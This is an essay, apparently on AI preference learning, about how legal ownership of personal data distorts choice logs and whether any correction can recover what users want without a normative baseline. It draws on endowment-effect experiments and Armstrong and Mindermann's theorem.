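| Equal weight to A and B | 31% | −0.80 | Yes |
| Neither side holds the right | 26% in the invented survey | −1.06 | **No**, it needs a survey and an estimate of its noise |
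| User's own choice | 10–52%, depending on the switchers | −2.20 to +0.08 | **No**, the developer must ask users |

### Aligning with roles or fair claims instead

The choice of baseline matters less if preference scores don't decide what an AI system may do. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these norms. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change with context. Combining many people's preferences also doesn't show whether acting on the result would be acceptable.

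An assistant that handles data requests might follow a rule like a lawyer's duty of confidentiality and release nothing without the user's informed instruction. It would not need to know whether 52% or 10% of users prefer privacy, because it would ask each user. Preference data would still be useful, but for fewer purposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, such as choosing the clearest wording for a request. They also criticize current training for confusing judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. A developer could therefore ask raters whether a reply respects confidentiality rather than which reply they prefer.

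Roles matter to such ratings. Li gives the example of nurses, who may focus on holistic care, and physicians, who may focus on diagnosis and treatment. Merging their preferences could hide this difference. But norms for a role also depend on who owns what. In regime B the firm is already allowed to use the data, so a duty not to release them does little for the user. The negotiators would have to choose a baseline together by deciding whether the norm should go beyond the law.

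A related approach starts from the claims that different people have on a system. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that we should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than for the "true" moral principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers the claims of users, developers and society, and would settle them by principles reached through a fair process of social deliberation. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this in *A Matter of Principle?* into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They object that making a system follow people's intentions, or be "helpful, honest and harmless", gives too little guidance when several parties are involved and lacks the right kind of justification.

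This approach draws attention to people missing from the log. A user's posts may describe her friends, who have a claim to privacy even though nobody offered them $2. Preference data could inform the deliberation by showing how much an outcome matters to those who did choose, but it would not settle whose claim should prevail. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, follows the philosopher John Broome in defending respect for claims in proportion to their strength, and it proposes adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. But a developer who measures strength in money has to decide whether the median user in Winegar and Sunstein's survey has a claim worth $5 or $80.

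### Objections and replies

Whoever chooses a baseline still holds that power after publishing it. A firm that profits from data could announce that it had adopted regime B, explain why, and carry on. Even a well-chosen principle can be applied in different ways. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that principles conflict, that annotators decide how to balance them, and that a bare choice between two replies does not show how they did so. The paper warns of "alignment-washing", in which the process creates a false sense of ethical compliance.

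Defenders of openness can reply that a developer who keeps the baseline secret has the same power, but fewer people can notice how it is used. An outsider who knows that the developer chose regime B can compare the scores with those under regime A, but only if the developer publishes the alternative scores or gives others enough data to calculate them. Even then, an outsider who finds a mistake may be unable to make the developer correct it. Disclosure would be more effective if a regulator or users' association had the power to reject a baseline.

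Letting the public decide raises a different worry, because participants bring the rights and wealth that existing law gave them. Existing law may also shape their votes, as Sunstein suggests. People with little money may be unable to take a day off to deliberate. Li warns that the quality of participatory alignment could depend on the available social infrastructure, and that it could worsen existing inequalities.

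Organisers cannot recruit people who have lived without law, but they can reduce the advantage of those who already hold rights. They can pay participants, include people from both regimes, and ask each group to defend the other's rule before voting. They should then report each group's votes separately. If users from regimes A and B still prefer their own country's law, the procedure has not produced a baseline independent of those laws. The result may still be a fair compromise, which is closer to what Gabriel asks for than a discovery about what people want.

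Users may also misunderstand the options, especially when asked which legal regime an assistant should assume. Bernheim and Rangel's rule about misunderstood choices applies here too. The organisers can describe what the assistant would do in a few cases and check that participants can predict what it would do in another. But excluding everyone who fails the check may mostly exclude people with less education, whose interests the baseline also affects. For people who can't make an informed choice at all, Bernheim and Rangel suggest substituting the choices of similar people who can. Someone then has to decide who counts as similar, and a user who has never owned her data may not resemble one who has.

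## Does holding a right change what people want, or only how they answer?

Goldin and Reck found it hard to imagine a convincing test for π, the share of a default's effect on choices that reflects a person's real interests. Experiments on buying and selling can at least help to show why a legal right affects choices. If owners ask for more than buyers offer because they misread the question or haggle out of habit, the gap is an artefact that a developer can remove by measuring better. But if owning a thing makes people want it more, a model that removes the gap will be wrong about what they want.

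### Trading mugs for chocolate

In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave 76 students a coffee mug each, had them fill in a short questionnaire, and then offered to swap the mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. He gave 87 other students the chocolate and offered to swap it for the mug. A third group of 55 started with neither and picked one.

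| What the student started with | Share who ended up with the mug | Lead of the mug over chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 89% | +2.09 |
| Neither | 56% | +0.24 |
| Chocolate | 10% | −2.20 |

The last column applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the shares. A preference model trained on the students who started with a mug would rate mugs far above chocolate, and one trained on those who started with chocolate would do the opposite. If ownership pushed students only toward keeping what they had, 10% would have ended up with the mug and 11% with the chocolate whatever they started with. The other 79% would have kept whichever item they started with, compared with 42% of users in the privacy example.

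Differences in wealth can't explain this result, because every student could leave with either object. The effort of trading can't explain it either, since a student who wanted to swap only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper.

In a second experiment, Knetsch gave 41 students two smaller chocolate bars and asked the minimum number of dollars they would accept for them. He gave 39 others two dollar bills and asked the minimum number of bars they would accept for the money. On average, students valued the chocolate at $1.83 if they started with it and $0.90 if they started with the money.

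### Paying for anonymity with a gift card

The figures in the privacy example are close to those from a real experiment in Acquisti, John and Loewenstein's *What Is Privacy Worth*. Research assistants stopped women entering two clothing shops in a mall near Pittsburgh and offered them a gift card for completing a survey. The survey was a decoy. The researchers wanted to see whether each woman would take an anonymous $10 card or a $12 card that would link her name to whatever she bought with it.

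| How the assistant made the offer | Shoppers who took the anonymous card | Share | Lead of anonymity over $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave her the $10 card, then offered a swap | 37 of 71 | 52.1% | +0.08 |
| Offered a free choice, describing the $10 card first | 35 of 83 | 42.2% | −0.32 |
| Offered a free choice, describing the $12 card first | 16 of 60 | 26.7% | −1.01 |
| Gave her the $12 card, then offered a swap | 6 of 62 | 9.7% | −2.23 |

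In a fifth condition, the anonymous card was worth $12 and the other $10. Almost everyone (95.7%) took the anonymous card, which suggests that shoppers understood the offer.

The developer in the privacy example had no value for d, the lead of privacy when nobody holds the right. The free choices give two values, depending on which card the assistant described first. If she described the anonymous card first, d is −0.32, so starting with anonymity adds 0.40 to its lead and starting without it subtracts 1.92. If she described the other card first, d is −1.01, so starting with anonymity adds 1.10 and starting without it subtracts 1.22. The order of the descriptions therefore changes the estimate of desire considerably, although the difference between the two free-choice groups was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). The difference between the two groups who started with a card was highly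 significant.

When the researchers asked shoppers to explain their choice, those who took the anonymous card often said they didn't want to be linked to their purchases. Those who took the other card mostly said it was worth more. None of the answers quoted in the paper mentions which card the shopper started with. People may therefore be unable to tell a developer how much a right has influenced them.

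The researchers estimate that WTA for this kind of privacy was 5.47 times WTP, assuming that shoppers who took the anonymous card valued anonymity at exactly $2 and those who took the $12 card valued it at nothing. If the second group valued it at $1 instead, the ratio would be only about 1.4. The experiment shows clearly that the starting card changed what shoppers chose, but it gives little information about how far apart their WTA and WTP were.

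### Whether better procedures remove the gap

In 2005, the economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that gaps like these might come from subjects' misconceptions about the experiment. Many experimenters draw the price at random, as Lin and Strulov-Shlain did, so that people gain nothing by misstating the lowest price they would accept or the highest they would pay. Someone used to haggling may still ask for more when selling and offer less when buying.

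Plott and Zeiler combined the precautions that earlier researchers had used separately. When they trained subjects in the procedure, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, the gap for mugs disappeared. In a 2007 paper, they found that changing the procedure could also eliminate the reluctance to trade in exchange experiments like Knetsch's. A student who receives a mug from an experimenter may infer that it is the better item. The student may also not want to reject a gift in public, and Knetsch's students had to hold up their coloured paper in class.

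Gregory Klass and Zeiler presented the criticism to legal scholars in 2013. They objected that lawyers often treat any gap between buyers' and sellers' prices as proof that ownership makes people value things more, when ownership is only one possible explanation. They considered the evidence for this explanation weak, because the gap disappears when experimenters rule out the alternatives. If they are right, Sunstein's claim that the law shapes preferences loses much of its experimental support, since he relied on earlier studies of the same kind.

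In the main reply, Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden (2011) repeated Plott and Zeiler's 2005 procedures. They again found no gap between selling and buying prices for mugs, but they did find one for lottery tickets. Plott and Zeiler answered that the lottery data were a poor test because they had used the lotteries to train subjects. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, later reanalysed five lotteries from the 2011 study. Depending on the lottery, people on average asked 1.11 to 2.19 times as much to sell a ticket as they offered to buy one. The median ratio was never above 1.33, so the gap was often small.

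Knetsch's second experiment also suggests that misunderstanding doesn't explain everything. Before the real trades, he asked students to name a selling price for an imaginary ticket worth $2.50, and he stopped the session if more than a quarter of the group got it wrong, which happened with four groups. In the groups that passed, students who owned the chocolate still valued it twice as much as those who didn't. But this practice round involved no money, and Plott and Zeiler's precautions went further.

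The gift-card shoppers never had to name a price, so confusion about how to name one can't explain their choices. They may still have taken the card they were handed as a recommendation. Describing a card first seems to have had an effect, which suggests that small cues of this kind matter.

A developer who collects new comparisons should use all of Plott and Zeiler's precautions, since they take little effort and make any remaining gap more informative. She can't apply them to an existing log. She also shouldn't dismiss every cue as an artefact. A legislature that gives people a right to their data may intend to suggest that they deserve it, as an experimenter who says "this is yours" may do by accident. Removing that cue could then remove part of the law's real effect.

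### Gaps for different kinds of goods

The gap tends to be larger for goods that people rarely buy. In a 2002 review, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell found an average ratio of 2.92 for ordinary private goods, which *What Is Privacy Worth* compares with its own ratio. The average was about 2 for lotteries, and about 10 both for health and safety and for public goods such as a clean environment. A 2014 meta-analysis by Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt found a similar pattern.

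In surveys that Knetsch cites, people demanded much more to accept environmental damage than they said they would pay to prevent it. Duck hunters said they would pay an average of $247 to prevent the loss of a habitat but would demand $1,044, about four times as much, to accept it. In another survey, people demanded 5 to more than 16 times what they would pay to accept hazier views.

Personal data are probably closer to these goods than to mugs. Most people have seen a mug with a price on it, but few have sold their location history. There is evidence that careful procedures remove the gap for mugs, but the gap for goods like mugs was small to begin with. Much of the evidence for the largest gaps, though, comes from hypothetical surveys, which give people little reason to think hard about their answers.

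### Why no fixed discount works

Suppose a developer knows that sellers ask for twice what buyers offer. She might halve every price in a log of sales to estimate what the same people would pay. This would be correct under a simple version of loss aversion, the usual explanation of the endowment effect. Let V be what a thing is worth to someone in money, and let λ be how much more a loss counts for her than an equal gain. A seller loses the thing and gains money, while a buyer loses money and gains the thing, so

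WTA = λV and WTP = V / λ

WTA is then λ² times WTP. For example, if V is $2 and λ is 1.5, a person asks for $3 to sell and offers $1.33 to buy. If everyone had the same λ, the same discount would convert anyone's selling price into their buying price.

Chapman and colleagues tested this account in surveys of 4,000 American adults between 2015 and 2020. Unlike most researchers, they asked each participant both to buy and to sell. One ticket gave a 50% chance of 10,000 points, worth about $10, and otherwise nothing. Each row of a list offered a different number of points for the ticket, and participants chose whether to keep it or sell it. Elsewhere in the survey, they received 10,000 points and chose whether to spend some on the same ticket. The researchers trained participants to use the lists, tested their understanding, and paid them according to one or two randomly selected choices.

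On average, participants asked for 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it (willingness to accept, or WTA) and offered 68% to buy it (willingness to pay, or WTP). But people who asked for more did not tend to offer more. The correlation between WTA and WTP was −0.11 after correcting for measurement error, so one explains only about 1% of the variation in the other.

Careless answers do not explain this, since participants answered most questions in two versions and the correlations between versions ranged from 0.64 to 0.83. Willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) were also strongly related to different sets of other choices about risk. People who asked for a lot when selling a ticket also valued gambles highly in other questions that presented a gamble and asked what certain amount of money would be equally good. Answers to questions that started with a certain amount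 were more closely related to WTP. WTA and WTP therefore both measure something stable about a person, but they seem to measure different things.

A discount can still correct an average, since multiplying selling prices by 0.76 gives the average buying price across all participants. But if one person would sell the $10 ticket for 6,000 points and another for 3,000, the best guess for both buying prices is close to the average of about 3,400, whereas the discount predicts about 4,500 and 2,300. The ratios between each person's two prices don't give an obvious discount either, since their mean was 2.07 and their median 1.18.

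About 30% of participants offered more for a ticket than they asked for it, so a discount would move their price in the wrong direction. That share could be as low as 15% under a different reading of the price lists. Carelessness alone doesn't explain the pattern, since 65% of those who did this for one ticket also did it for the other.

These people also complicate the comparison of legal regimes. Suppose a user would sell her privacy for $1.50 but pay $2.50 for it. At a price of $2, she sells if she owns it and buys if she doesn't, which violates Goldin and Reck's assumption that a right pushes everyone's choices in the same direction. If users' buying and selling prices were unrelated, about 5% of users would choose privacy under both regimes and 43% would choose the money under both. The share of these consistent users who prefer privacy would then be 11%, compared with 17% under Goldin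 and Reck's assumption. People may not value privacy the way they value lottery tickets, and a developer would need both prices from the same people to find out.

Chapman and colleagues also found little sign that loss aversion causes the gap. They measured loss aversion in three ways, for instance by asking how large a possible loss people would accept for an even chance of winning 5,000 points. In the whole sample, more loss-averse participants did not have larger gaps on any measure, and on one they had smaller gaps. Of 150 comparisons across various groups and measures, only 6 showed a significant positive relationship between loss aversion and the gap, while 20 showed a significant negative one.

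The relationship looked more positive, however, among the 5–10% of participants who scored highest on a reasoning test, and an earlier study of Brown University students had found a positive one. WTA and WTP were also more closely related among the top 5%, with a correlation of 0.32. A correction could therefore work better in a developer's tests on students than it would for the public.

Researchers disagree about whether loss aversion has the predicted relationship with the endowment effect. Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann found it in Germany, using a physical object, but Dietmar Fehr and Dorothea Kübler found none in a representative German sample. Fehr and Kübler did find that their measure of the endowment effect was related to whether people moved house and owned shares. This suggests that the effect is more than a habit of answering experimenters' questions, though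 a lasting habit of mind could influence both the measure and these decisions without being a want.

### Four explanations and what a correction should remove

If loss aversion doesn't explain the gap, other causes may. Four are especially relevant to legal rights, and each calls for a different correction.

Knetsch's exchanges and the gift cards ruled out the wealth effect by giving both groups the same possible outcomes, but a right to a house or a lifetime of medical records could be worth enough for the effect to matter. A poor user who offers $1 for privacy may want it as much as a rich user who offers $20, so the correction should compare people at the same level of wealth without adjusting for differences in their tastes.

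People may be cautious when they are unsure what a thing is worth to them. Chapman and colleagues describe a theory in which someone who thinks an object could be worth anything from $2 to $5 asks for at least $5 to avoid giving up something valuable, and offers at most $2 to avoid overpaying. Willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP) would then be unrelated if knowing the top of a person's range didn't help predict the bottom. The theory fits the survey data, but so do several others, and the researchers don't claim to have determined which is correct.

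Users seem especially likely to be cautious about personal data, because few know what a firm could infer from it. The median answers of $5 and $80 in Winegar and Sunstein's survey might reflect ranges of this kind. A correction should reduce the uncertainty by telling users what their data reveals, and it should report whatever range remains. Replacing $2 and $5 with their average of $3.50 would attribute to the user a precise preference she doesn't have.

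Owning a thing may make people like it more or notice more of its good points. According to research that Chapman and colleagues cite, sellers of pens recall more of their attractive features than buyers do, and sellers of basketball tickets think about the game while buyers think about the cost of going. Fondness can't be the whole explanation, because people also ask more to sell a ticket that pays only money than they offer to buy one, and such a ticket gives them little to be fond of.

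If owners really do become attached to a right, a developer who removes that attachment from their scores underestimates how much losing the right would hurt them. A model for current owners should therefore include the attachment when predicting how much they want their privacy, but the developer should not assume that people who have never held the right feel the same way.

A user who feels that her privacy is rightfully hers may refuse both to sell it for $2 and to pay $2 for it. *What Is Privacy Worth* credits this explanation to the psychologist Shane Frederick. He suggested that sellers name high prices to show that their dignity is not for sale, while buyers name low ones because they reject the idea that they were entitled to less privacy in the first place.

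In that case, a low offer is not evidence that someone cares little about privacy. Lowering sellers' prices towards buyers' prices would treat buyers' protest offers as their true valuations and apply them to everyone. A better correction would score the outcome separately from how it came about, with one value for "my data stay private" and another for "the firm respected my right". Participants in Lin and Strulov-Shlain's survey who refused to share data at any price may have been expressing the second value.

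### Evidence that people care about rights themselves

People do seem to have tastes of this second kind. Hoffman and O'Shea (2002), in *Can Law and Economics Be Both Practical and Principled?*, review evidence that ordinary citizens have preferences about the legal system itself, including its rules and procedures. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler found that people place considerable value on procedures they consider fair. Other research suggests that people sometimes dislike having legal decisions made on economic grounds. Someone who feels this way might object to being asked "how much would you accept?" before thinking about the amount.

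Falk and colleagues' minimum-wage experiment may be another example, though a feeling of entitlement is only one possible explanation for its results. None of this research shows how much of the gap for privacy comes from such tastes.

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell accept that a taste for fairness can count towards a person's welfare, just as a taste for art or fine wine does. But as Hoffman and O'Shea report, they are reluctant to count an apparent preference that fades when the question changes in a trivial way. These two principles conflict when applied to the endowment effect, because a developer who thinks only the final outcome matters will regard a change in who holds the right as trivial, while a user who cares about the right itself will think it makes the question a different one.

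Kaplow and Shavell also criticised Lind and Tyler for not asking how much people would have paid for fairer procedures. Asking this presupposes that people have to buy fair procedure. Someone who believes she is entitled to a hearing might answer "nothing", and an economist who took her answer at face value would conclude that she didn't care about having one.

Hoffman and O'Shea suggest that the more evidence an economist finds of a seemingly irrational preference, the more she should regard it as stable and give it weight. By this standard, the endowment effect deserves some weight, since it recurs across goods and people. But a misunderstanding can also be stable, and finding it again in another survey would not make it a preference.

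### An experiment with real rights

A better test would use a right that people care about and would hold for a long time. For instance, an app could give half its users, chosen at random, a contractual right to control their data for a year. The firm would hold that right for the other half, who would receive money instead. Researchers would then offer each group the chance to trade, and vary the conditions to see which of them narrowed the gap:

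| Possible cause of the gap | Change that should narrow it |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding or social pressure | Paid practice, and offers that users answer in private |
| Wealth | More money for users without the right, to make both groups equally well off |
| Caution | A clear account of what the data reveal and who would see them |
| Attachment | An offer on the first day instead of after six months |
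| A sense of what is rightfully one's own | Telling users that a coin toss decided who got the right, instead of that the data belong to them |

The researchers should ask some users for both a buying and a selling price, months apart, to see whether the two are as unrelated as they are for lotteries. They should also reassign the right halfway through for some users. If former owners still valued privacy more than people who never held the right, owning it would have had an effect that lasted after they lost it.

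Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the one with gift cards. With about 65 people in each group, even a change that halved the gap between 52% and 10% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Some changes could also have more than one effect. Telling users what their data reveal might make them less cautious but also make them feel more strongly that the data are theirs, so the gap could stay the same even if both explanations were correct.

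Mugs and lottery tickets are weak stand-ins for a legal right. A student who has owned a mug for ten minutes hasn't made any plans that depend on it, and she is unlikely to feel wronged if the experimenter gives her chocolate instead. People live with legal rights for years, see others holding the same rights, and hear public arguments about why they deserve them. Even a year-long contract with an app would lack much of this. The land titles in Buenos Aires came closer, but Di Tella and colleagues asked the families about their beliefs, not the prices at which they would buy or sell their homes.

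## Can any correction do without a normative baseline?

Even if a large experiment showed why a right affects choices, the developer would still have to decide which parts of the effect to remove from her scores. In the privacy example, she can't make that decision from data on choices under regimes A and B, however much she collects.

### Three populations that fit the same logs

The developer got two equations from the logs, d + a = 0.08 and d − b = −2.20. Here d is privacy's lead over $2 when neither side holds the right, and a and b are the effects of holding it and lacking it. The equations determine the total effect, a + b = 2.28, but not how it divides between a and b. If she raises d by k, lowers a by k and raises b by k, both equations still hold, and her model gives every recorded choice the same probability as before.

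| What the right does | d | a | b | Share choosing privacy in A | Share in B | Share if neither side holds the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only lacking it changes choices | +0.08 | 0 | 2.28 | 52% | 10% | 52% |
| Holding it and lacking it matter equally | −1.06 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 52% | 10% | 25.8% |
| Only holding it changes choices | −2.20 | 2.28 | 0 | 52% | 10% | 10% |

Even the range from 10% to 52% depends on the assumption that neither a nor b is negative. But a could be negative if owning their data made people worry about it less. For example, the logs also fit a population with a = −1.92, b = 4.20 and d = 2.00, in which 88% of people would choose privacy if neither side held the right.

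The tie matters when an assistant has to act. Suppose it should keep data private by default if at least 30% of users want privacy, and release the data otherwise. Suppose also that what people want is what they would choose if neither side held the right. The assistant should then keep the data private in the table's first population and release them in its last. Any procedure that uses only the logs has the same information in both cases, so it recommends privacy with the same probability q. It is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first population and q in the last. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this for any two situations that produce the same records but call for different actions. In the worst case, no analysis of the logs does better than a coin toss, however many records the developer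 collects. The paper adds that this doesn't rule out learning what people prefer, since the proof applies only when the records are indistinguishable.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The privacy example is one case of a result that holds for any kind of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions. The planner includes all her reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only her policy π, which is what she does in each situation. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if p(R) = π.

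Their theorem states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is short, because one can always pick a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. In the privacy example, the theorem permits stranger explanations than those in the table. Users might always choose the opposite of what they want, in which case 48% of those in regime A and 90% of those in regime B want privacy.

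Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject such an explanation as needlessly complicated, as scientists normally would. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Every explanation has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than a description of the policy. "She acts this way and wants nothing" and "she wants to do exactly what she does" are both hardly longer than that description. Someone who wants the reverse and acts against her wants also behaves just like the original person, so a sensible account of what users want is about as simple as its exact opposite.

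Mistakes of this kind can be serious. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a system does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the person's environment and policy perfectly, including what she would do under laws that no country has passed. This makes the result stronger, because a real developer knows less. The theorem also places no restriction on the planner, which is the assumption that critics can most easily reject.

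The argument about simplicity requires a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the empty ones. They point out that a full account of human bias would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. Even if the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation is only as simple as the empty ones, so simplicity still doesn't single it out.

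*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) argues against explaining behaviour by preferences. It treats rationality as a social norm that people learn, which it says requires fewer assumptions than a built-in drive to maximise utility plus a utility function for every context. On this view, a regime A user who refuses $2 may be doing what she has learned owners do. This explanation is close to "she acts this way and wants nothing". It fits the privacy logs as well as the table's three populations do, but it leaves the developer no d to recover.

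### What an extra assumption can recover

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". The term covers any assumption about wants or planning that behaviour can't establish, including the assumption that people rarely choose the opposite of what they want. The theorem therefore shows that a developer needs some assumption of this kind, but not that she needs a moral judgement about who should own data.

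She could assume that a bias takes a particular form. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for temptation. Its simulated people walk around a small town looking for somewhere to eat, and may give too much weight to immediate pleasure. In one example, someone eats at a doughnut chain twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts. The paper's model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because it can explain the doughnut visits as temptation from passing too close to the shop.

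Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar walks, after showing them earlier evidence that the walker liked the café. The participants too rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. This supports the model as an account of how people judge one another, but these people could share a mistaken assumption. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few observed actions often fit several explanations.

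The legal equivalent would be to assume that holding a right and lacking it have equally strong effects. This assumption would select the table's middle row, but a different assumption could select another row that fits equally well.

*Welfare Preferences and Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) describes this choice in general terms. A "distortion function" turns a person's underlying ranking into the different rankings she reveals in different circumstances, and an economist may have several conjectures about which function is at work. Suppose a user can keep her data private, sell it to a licensed research body or sell it to anyone. If she owns the data, she ranks these options as keep, research, anyone. If the firm owns it, she ranks them as research, anyone, keep. If the developer assumes that a law can do no more than swap two adjacent options in her underlying ranking,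 the only underlying ranking that fits is research, keep, anyone. But if the developer instead assumes that losing ownership pushes "keep" to the bottom, her ranking as an owner could be her true one.

Mistaken beliefs are easier to deal with. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes someone who wants a robot to reach some treasure. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid reappears on the right, so she prefers to see it move left. One existing method would infer that she values the left edge for its own sake. The paper's method separately estimates what she expects to happen next, so the reward function still rewards reaching the treasure. The same method could help with the regime B user who kept his $2 because he thought he already owned his data.

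They prove that the method works under two axioms. The first is that a reward function can represent the person's preferences over complete futures. The second is that she judges a short sequence of events by the future she imagines will follow it, and thinks the effects of any short sequence eventually wear off. Someone who believes that a leaked medical record stays leaked, and that a record she keeps private stays private, doesn't satisfy the second axiom. And if a user understands the law perfectly but is still reluctant to part with her data, the method has no false belief to remove.

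Even the Bradley–Terry formula rests on an assumption about how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares what an observer can learn, under different assumptions, about the preferences of people who are still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that they eventually do about as well as they could have done, she can identify their favorite action in each situation but not how they rank the others. If she assumes they follow the same kind of noisy choice formula that preference models use, she can estimate the whole reward function.

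That formula treats inconsistent choices as noise. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) shows that a fully rational person forced to choose between options she can't compare will appear to make mistakes. If this describes the 420 users who would neither sell nor buy privacy for $2, a model that corrects their "errors" assigns them a ranking of privacy and $2 that they don't have.

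Another possibility is to look at how people decide as well as what they decide. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may expect to win and want the money. Or she may have concluded from Bob's confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only by knowing what each part of the program represented. With a human user, the observer would have to know that some signal in the brain meant "I want this" rather than "this is mine".

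### Where judgement enters each correction

Evidence could settle some of these assumptions but not others. Each correction relies on some claims about the world that a developer could test, but it also leaves open at least one question about which facts should count.

| Correction | Questions that evidence could answer | Question that needs a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Treating laws as limits | What did the law forbid, and did people know? | Which missing options count as limits? |
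| Comparing and weighting regimes | Are the users alike? Does the right push them all in the same direction? | How much should each regime count for people who switch? |
| Pairing statements with choices | How noisy are the answers, and do they change with the law? | Which source should win when the two conflict? |
| Recording the legal context | Who held the right when the user chose? | Which legal context should the model assume when it gives advice? |

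Regime C needs the least judgement, because a developer can exclude records with only one option regardless of her views on who should own data. Regime B is harder, because the limits she finds depend on whether she lists options from the user's side or the firm's. She can learn from a statute which options each law removed, but not which law to use as the baseline.

Once the developer has decided whom the model should serve, weighting people is mostly a factual matter, because a census can show how many of them are old or young, but it can't show how much weight a legal regime should get. A developer can still test the assumptions behind the range of 10% to 52%, for instance by offering the same people both the buyer's and the seller's choice and counting how many react perversely by buying privacy they would have sold.

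When statements and choices conflict, research can often explain why. If users think about leaks only when a sale is real, most people would trust the sale more than the survey, though this is still a judgement. That judgement is more contentious if the survey and the sale differ because users feel that their data are rightfully theirs. Evidence could show that they have this feeling, but the developer would have to decide whether it should count.

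Sometimes the legal context at deployment is a plain fact, as when an assistant predicts how a user under regime A will respond to an offer and so should use regime A's label. But if a legislature asks whether to replace regime A with regime B, it wants the system to assess the current law, so the developer needs a reason for using that law as the baseline.

Her choice may also affect later data. *What Is Privacy Worth* suggests that people who feel they have less privacy may value it less, accept money for their data more readily, and then feel they have even less privacy. An assistant set to regime B could start such a cycle by releasing more data. Later logs would then seem to confirm that its users cared little about privacy.

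### Observing a choice when neither side holds the right

A defender of correction has a good answer to the three populations. The developer can observe people choosing when neither side holds the thing, as Knetsch did with students who began with neither a mug nor chocolate. If about 26% of users chose privacy under these conditions, only the table's middle row would fit. The experiment would supply the missing equation and solve the mathematical problem. The developer would then know d, but would still have to ask whether it is what users want.

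One difficulty is that the law has usually allocated rights already, so there is no state without them to observe. Knetsch's students started with neither object, but Knetsch controlled both and let each student take one, which is itself an allocation of rights. For personal data, having no rule favours the firm, as Sunstein's argument implied. Even for things that have no owner, such as fish in the open sea, the law commonly lets whoever catches them keep them.

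The other difficulty would remain even if an experimenter could create a perfectly neutral state. She would have three percentages, from owners, buyers and people who were neither, and would need a reason to call the last one undistorted. She might argue that people judge most clearly when they have nothing to lose. Others might trust owners, because they know what privacy is like, or buyers, because they show that they will give something up for it. All of them could accept the same data and predict the same behaviour.

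Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already allows for this experiment, since it assumes the observer knows what people would do in every situation. Their discussion of manipulation has a similar problem. They define an AI system as overriding a person's wants when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those wants badly. But they note there is "no natural zero or default", because a system that could have helped her act more rationally and didn't would also count as overriding them.

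Economists make a comparable choice when they fix the value of one action in advance, which they call an anchor. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of people reading serialised fiction, in which the researchers set the value of stopping to zero. This is plausible because someone who stops gets nothing more. But Rawat and Rust call such assumptions "far from innocuous" in general. With the wrong anchor, a model can fit behaviour perfectly but estimate the wrong rewards and mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. Treating the free choice as the standard for privacy is also an anchor, but privacy has no obvious option, like stopping reading, whose value can plausibly be set to zero.

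### Decisions that need no baseline

A developer can avoid the problem when her decision doesn't depend on d. Rawat and Rust report that economists can predict behaviour in some new situations even when they can't identify people's preferences. Suppose the firm raises its offer from $2 to $4 in both regimes, and this lowers privacy's lead by 1.00, as in the earlier survey example. In all three populations in the table, 28.5% of users would then choose privacy in regime A and about 4% in regime B. The populations differ only in what users would choose if neither side held the right.

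Some rankings also hold under any shared baseline. If users protect medical records more often than shopping histories in both regimes, medical records score higher however the developer weights the two regimes. The ranking could reverse only if she used a different baseline for each kind of data, such as regime A users' choices for shopping histories and regime B users' choices for medical records.

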